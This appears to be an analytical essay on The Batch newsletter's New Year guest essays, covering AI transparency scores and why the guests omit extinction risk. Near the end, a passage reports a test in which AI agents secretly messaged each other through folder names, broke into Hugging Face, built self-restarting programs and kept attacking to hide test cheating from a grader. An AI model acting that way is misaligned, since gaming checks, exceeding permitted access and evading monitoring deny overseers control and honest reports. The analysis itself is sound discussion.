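Liang wrote at the end of 2023 that transparency had declined for three years and that "maybe we can start to reverse the trend" in 2024. His own centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index makes this easy to check. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests.

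| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The trend did reverse within five months of the essay. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise in 2024 to a change of method. In the first round, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In the second, they asked companies to send in reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. The new method therefore raised the scores by getting companies to disclose more.

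After improving, the average fell to 40.69 in the latest edition. Liang helped write the announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). He had used the same phrase in his essay two years earlier.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged and made several others stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point by broadly describing what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly. Without them the average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the drop.

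Other evidence of a decline does not depend on the scoring. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators to both older and newer models. They compared 24 pairs of successive releases. Disclosure about the first and largest stage of training fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. A steady score could still hide losses, because a developer might start publishing one fact and stop publishing another. The sample includes only models that anyone can download, so the results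 don't cover closed ones such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, the results suggest that stricter marking does not fully explain the decline.

In his essay, Liang listed what the public didn't know about the leading models, including their training data, the values they follow and how people use them. By 2025, companies had become fairly open about how their models should behave, earning 67 percent of the available points for this, compared with 25 percent for usage and 15 percent for the properties of their training data. But readers can't tell from a published list of permitted behaviour who chose the values behind it, and Liang wanted that choice to be democratic.

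Companies have only partly met his call for safety evaluations. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. The researchers' explanation is that good test scores help to sell a model, while a list of its risks could help someone sue the company.

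In his essay for 2026, Cox cited IBM's score of 95, which is the highest in the history of the index. He was also right that IBM led by 23 points, since Writer came second with 72. IBM was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, and the only one to publish a risk evaluation that others can reproduce. But the index awards points for disclosure, and a company earns as many for reporting alarming test results as for reporting reassuring ones, so the score does not show that IBM's models are safer than others.

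The index gives less support to Cox's wider case for open models. Developers who let anyone download their models scored higher on average, but Writer came second with a closed model, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half with open ones. Cox had praised Chinese developers for "walking the walk" on openness, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Islam and Zaman also found that DeepSeek's score for disclosure about training fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over six releases. Cox's praise for the Allen Institute has much better support, as its OLMo models rose from 15 points to 17.

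## Why do the essays not discuss catastrophic risk?

At least seven of the 44 guests have publicly called human extinction a risk of AI. Dawn Song, Sutskever, Bengio, Been Kim, Scott, Suleyman and Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. None of the seven mentioned extinction in their essays for The Batch.

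The guests may have left out catastrophic risk because the staff asked them for their hopes. The newsletter also covers fears separately, in its Halloween issue, and its founder thinks talk of extinction does harm. Or the guests may have wanted to write about other things.

### A question about hopes

People asked for a hope usually describe something they want rather than something they want to avoid, such as extinction. If the question is why the essays don't discuss catastrophic risk, other people who answered it should have left the subject out too.

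Around New Year 2023, Ng asked his followers on LinkedIn and Twitter what they wanted from AI that year. In The Batch's *What the AI Community Wants in 2023* (2023), he reported that their main social concerns were fairness, bias and regulation. He gave the example of stopping image generators from producing unwanted sexualized pictures of women. People also hoped for progress in farming and health care, more open-source code, better training and new jobs. The letter does not mention extinction, but it is Ng's summary of a long discussion, and he may have left out answers he found far-fetched.

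Readers' own words are better evidence. For New Year 2026, DeepLearning.AI's sister newsletter, Data Points, printed hopes from 19 readers in *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One* and *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part Two*. One of them, Patrick Sieber, wrote about curing common cancers. Of the other 18, only Jen Gennai clearly names AI safety in general, or alignment, as seven of the 44 guest essays do.

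Two more readers come close. Ethan Flory wanted developers to train models for "actual human benefit" instead of engagement, which is a description of alignment, though he didn't use the term. He imagined a model that helps someone through 30 drafts of an email when it should tell them after five minutes that the email is good enough. Carlo Barth wrote about "alignment" by name, but he was asking for assistants that remember each user's knowledge and goals. Counting both, the readers' share is 3 in 18, almost the same as the guests'. Most of the other readers wrote about practical matters, such as AI that uses less water or a model that runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

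Gennai was also the only reader to write about catastrophe. She thought 2026 might bring a disastrous breakdown or a major attack, and hoped AI would face its hardest test yet and prove able to prevent widespread harm. One of the 18 readers therefore raised the subject, and none of the 44 guests did. That difference could easily be a coincidence. If the one person who mentioned catastrophe had been picked at random from all 62, the chance of picking a reader would have been 18 in 62, or 29 percent.

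The readers' answers suggest that the question explains much of why the essays don't discuss catastrophic risk, since people with no connection to the guest list answered in much the same way. But these readers chose a newsletter from Ng's company and may share his outlook. Gennai's answer also shows that a fear is easy to rephrase as a hope, so the question makes guests less likely to write about risk but doesn't prevent it. An editor who also wanted to hear about dangers could ask for expectations, as Turing Post's *FOD#33* did when it gathered predictions for 2024 from Bengio and others.

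### What the Halloween issues cover

The staff have said that their Halloween and winter holiday issues deal with the year's harms. If the staff save their fears for the Halloween issue, catastrophic risk should appear there.

| Halloween issue | Fears it covers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | AI destroying humanity, deepfakes, surveillance, bias, job losses, a collapse in funding |
| 2023 | Deadly advice from chatbots, crime, loss of training data, job losses, a financial bubble |
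| 2024 | Energy use, regulation, programmers' jobs, unreliable benchmarks, training on AI-generated data |
| 2025 | Delusions among chatbot users, a financial bubble, loss of web data, autonomous weapons |
| 2026 | Agents escaping human control, AI tools leaking users' ideas, and two fears called "Witch Hunts" and "the Mummy's Curse" |

Catastrophic risk was the first subject in The Batch's 2019 issue *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis*, published two months before the first New Year issue. "AI Goes Rogue" argued that humans dominate other species because they are smarter, so a smarter computer could dominate humans. It said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, could crash markets or launch missiles if it had access to the right systems. The staff then dismissed as "pure speculation" the idea that such intelligence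 would emerge from programs that play games or watch security cameras. They cited experts who expected AGI in anything from 10 to nearly 200 years, and told worried readers they had "plenty of time to work on safeguards". For now, they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and suggested international agreements like those that limit nuclear weapons.

Ten years is plenty of time only if the safeguards take less than ten years to build, and the staff did not estimate how long they would take. They also assumed that a computer would have to become sentient before it could be dangerous, but a program can do harm in pursuit of a goal without feeling anything.

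By the autumn of 2023, people were publicly debating whether AI could cause human extinction, but none of the five Halloween articles by The Batch's staff was about it. In *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, the article "AI Turns Deadly" is about bad advice from AI, such as a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot telling a user how to combine water, ammonia and bleach, which makes a lethal gas. The staff's introduction made fun of that spring's call for a six-month pause in AI training by proposing a six-month pause in the Earth's orbit.

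A year later, "Innovation Dies" (The Batch, 2024) treated laws meant to prevent catastrophe as the danger. It covered California's SB 1047, a bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down, and made them liable if the models helped someone carry out a cyberattack or design weapons of mass destruction. The staff called the governor's veto "a narrow escape" and objected that a developer can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded and modified, which is a real problem with the bill.

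The 2025 issue nearly returned to the subject. In the introduction to its email edition, The Batch (2025) asks whether developers are building "digital tricksters that pursue their own aims at our expense", which sounds like a reference to scheming, where a model hides its real goals from its developers. None of the four articles is about scheming. The web edition, The Batch's *Monsters of AI*, has a line about autonomous weapons instead of the one about tricksters. The staff may have planned an article on scheming and dropped it, or the line about tricksters may just have been a flourish.

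Loss of control came back as a topic in 2026 because it had begun to happen on a small scale. The lead article in The Batch describes a July test in which OpenAI asked agents to exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave each other messages in folder names. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that restarted after someone deleted them. The agents went ahead with the break-in even though they had recognised that it was unethical.

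The staff still reached a reassuring conclusion, that developers need better engineering rather than a pause. The agents' only goal was to pass a test, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to hide their cheating from a check that OpenAI's grader never ran. OpenAI suggested that the breach was avoidable, since monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged it more than a day in advance, but the company hadn't used them on those tests. The staff's conclusion is a reasonable reading of one incident, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because agents with such a narrow goal did all this without anyone intending it.

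The Halloween issue therefore explains the New Year issue's cheerful tone, but not its omission of catastrophic risk. In three of the five years above, the staff's articles in the October issue also left out extinction and loss of control. Guests don't seem to follow the division between the two issues either, since Birhane and Luccioni both wrote about harms in the New Year issue.

### Ng's case against fears of extinction

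Ng made his fullest argument in the letter that opened the 2023 Halloween issue of The Batch. He had sought out people who worried about extinction and asked how it could happen. Some thought a criminal might use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought AI could wipe out humanity by accident, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and said they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to come and kill everyone.

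Ng also thought the fear was doing harm. High school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in his AI Fund's portfolio, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they didn't want to help cause extinction. Some large companies were lobbying governments to require licences for large models, which he believed would hold back open-source competitors. In a later letter in The Batch's *Safer and Sexier Chatbots, Better Images Through Reasoning*, he worried that exaggerated claims about AGI were also turning young people away from AI and programming.

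In an October 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng suggested reasons why knowledgeable people warn about AI's dangers. A company that calls its technology dangerous makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors, and the company can then present its own product as the safe one. Someone who gets attention for a mild warning may make a stronger one next time, and then feel bound to stay consistent. But Ng ended by saying that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

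That concession is important because Ng's motives can be questioned too. He sells AI courses and invests in AI companies, so he gains when people are enthusiastic about AI. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that executives who call for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

Ng also wrote about hype in the New Year issue itself, where his letter for 2026 proposed a "Turing-AGI Test". A judge gives a computer several days of remote work, such as training for a call-centre job and then taking calls, and the computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Ng thought it would be useful if every system failed, because that would deflate the hype about AGI. The test is a sensible check on claims that AI can replace workers, but it would reveal little about how dangerous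 a system is, since one that fails at answering customers' calls could still be very good at breaking into computers.

After the attack on Hugging Face, several AI executives backed calls to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported that Ng rejected the warnings of extinction, as he had at a US Senate forum in 2023. In his September letter in The Batch, Ng wrote that he saw no increase in the risk of extinction over the previous few months. He took the new cyberattack abilities seriously but expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they know more about their own systems. The number of agents didn't impress him, since his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. He thought the hard part of making biological weapons was laboratory work and manufacturing, which intelligence alone doesn't solve.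 He also compared an agent to a hammer, saying that he would be at fault if he dented a wall with one.

Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously could answer most of Ng's argument. Processes on a laptop do what programmers wrote them to do, and a hammer doesn't choose where to strike, whereas the agents found their own way into another company. Ng is right that the people who build and run agents should be held responsible, but deciding who is to blame for an accident doesn't tell us how likely it is.

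The vagueness of the scenarios also weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a prediction can be well founded without being detailed. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison is imperfect, because grandmasters have often beaten beginners, while no AI has overpowered humanity. The comparison with aliens is also poor, because several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people and nobody is trying to bring aliens here. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes Bengio's view that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a proposed prohibition on superintelligence as a demand for adequate safety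 measures. On this view, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as drug companies do, rather than critics having to prove that they are deadly.

The deepest disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Ng argued in September that engineers have to discover problems in practice before they can fix them, so a ten-year pause would delay the fixes by about ten years. He has a point, because some faults may show up only in more capable models, though researchers could keep studying existing ones during a pause. But his method fails if the first serious fault can't be undone. The Hugging Face attack fits his view, because people noticed it, stopped it and learned from it. The two sides disagree about whether a much more capable system would also give a warning that people could survive, and one incident can't settle that.

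No published source shows that Ng's opinions affected who was invited or what the guests wrote. The guest list is evidence that he did not screen guests for their views on risk. Scott, Suleyman and Tang had all signed the extinction statement, yet The Batch published Scott's essay two months after Ng's 2023 letter and the other two a year later. Subtler effects are harder to rule out, since a guest who knew Ng's views might have chosen another subject out of politeness. Ng had made his views public as early as the 2019 Halloween issue of The Batch, where he joked that a failed AI project was probably not the work of a neural network that had "set out to enslave humanity".

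### When the signatories wrote

Regardless of the host's views, guests could raise only the worries they had when they wrote, so the dates of their essays matter. All seven names were on the Center for AI Safety's list by 31 May 2023.

| Guest | Essay for | Before or after signing | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | 2020 | Before | Privacy and control of data |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2021 | Before | Language models and RLHF |
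| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Before | Models that reason |
| Been Kim | 2023 | Before | Interpretability |
| Kevin Scott | 2024 | After | Exponential growth in AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 2025 | After | AI agents |
| Audrey Tang | 2025 | After | Pluralistic alignment and social media |

Three of the seven guests who signed (Sutskever, Suleyman and Tang) explicitly mention safety or alignment in their essays, compared with four of the other 37. The signatories were apparently more willing to write about safety, though the numbers are small. None of them mentions extinction.

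Scott, Suleyman and Tang are the most informative cases because they had signed the statement 7 to 19 months before their essays came out, so their silence can't be explained by the idea being new to them. Scott and Suleyman were Microsoft executives writing for people who build software, and had good commercial reasons to talk about what AI would soon do. Tang wrote about a remedy for social division that was close to her work on Polis. Signing may also have meant less than it seems to, since agreeing to one sentence takes little effort and someone can think extinction deserves attention without thinking about it often.

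Timing is a simpler explanation for most guests, since 26 of the 44 essays appeared in the first four New Year issues, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI. Many researchers were already worried about extinction, but prominent ones said so in public less often. The center wrote that it wanted to make such concerns easier to voice. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the early signatories included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

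Bengio's views changed soon after he wrote for The Batch. His essay on reasoning appeared on 28 December 2022 and was mostly about how far AI still fell short of people. He described a promising approach called generative flow networks, which his group had started working on about a year earlier. He hoped that better reasoning would make systems less overconfident, among other benefits. He wrote that a model that is sure of a wrong answer may be amusing in a chatbot but can be "life-threatening" in a self-driving car or a medical system, and he mentioned no other danger. He ended by hoping that researchers would find what was missing between current AI and "human-level AI".

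Five months later he signed the extinction statement. In 2025 he went further and joined more than 1,000 experts and public figures in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. His support for the ban contrasts with his earlier hope of speeding up progress towards human-level AI, though the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence.

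The Batch has never published two New Year essays by the same person. If the staff had asked Bengio a year later, or asked him again, at least one of the essays would probably have discussed catastrophic risk.
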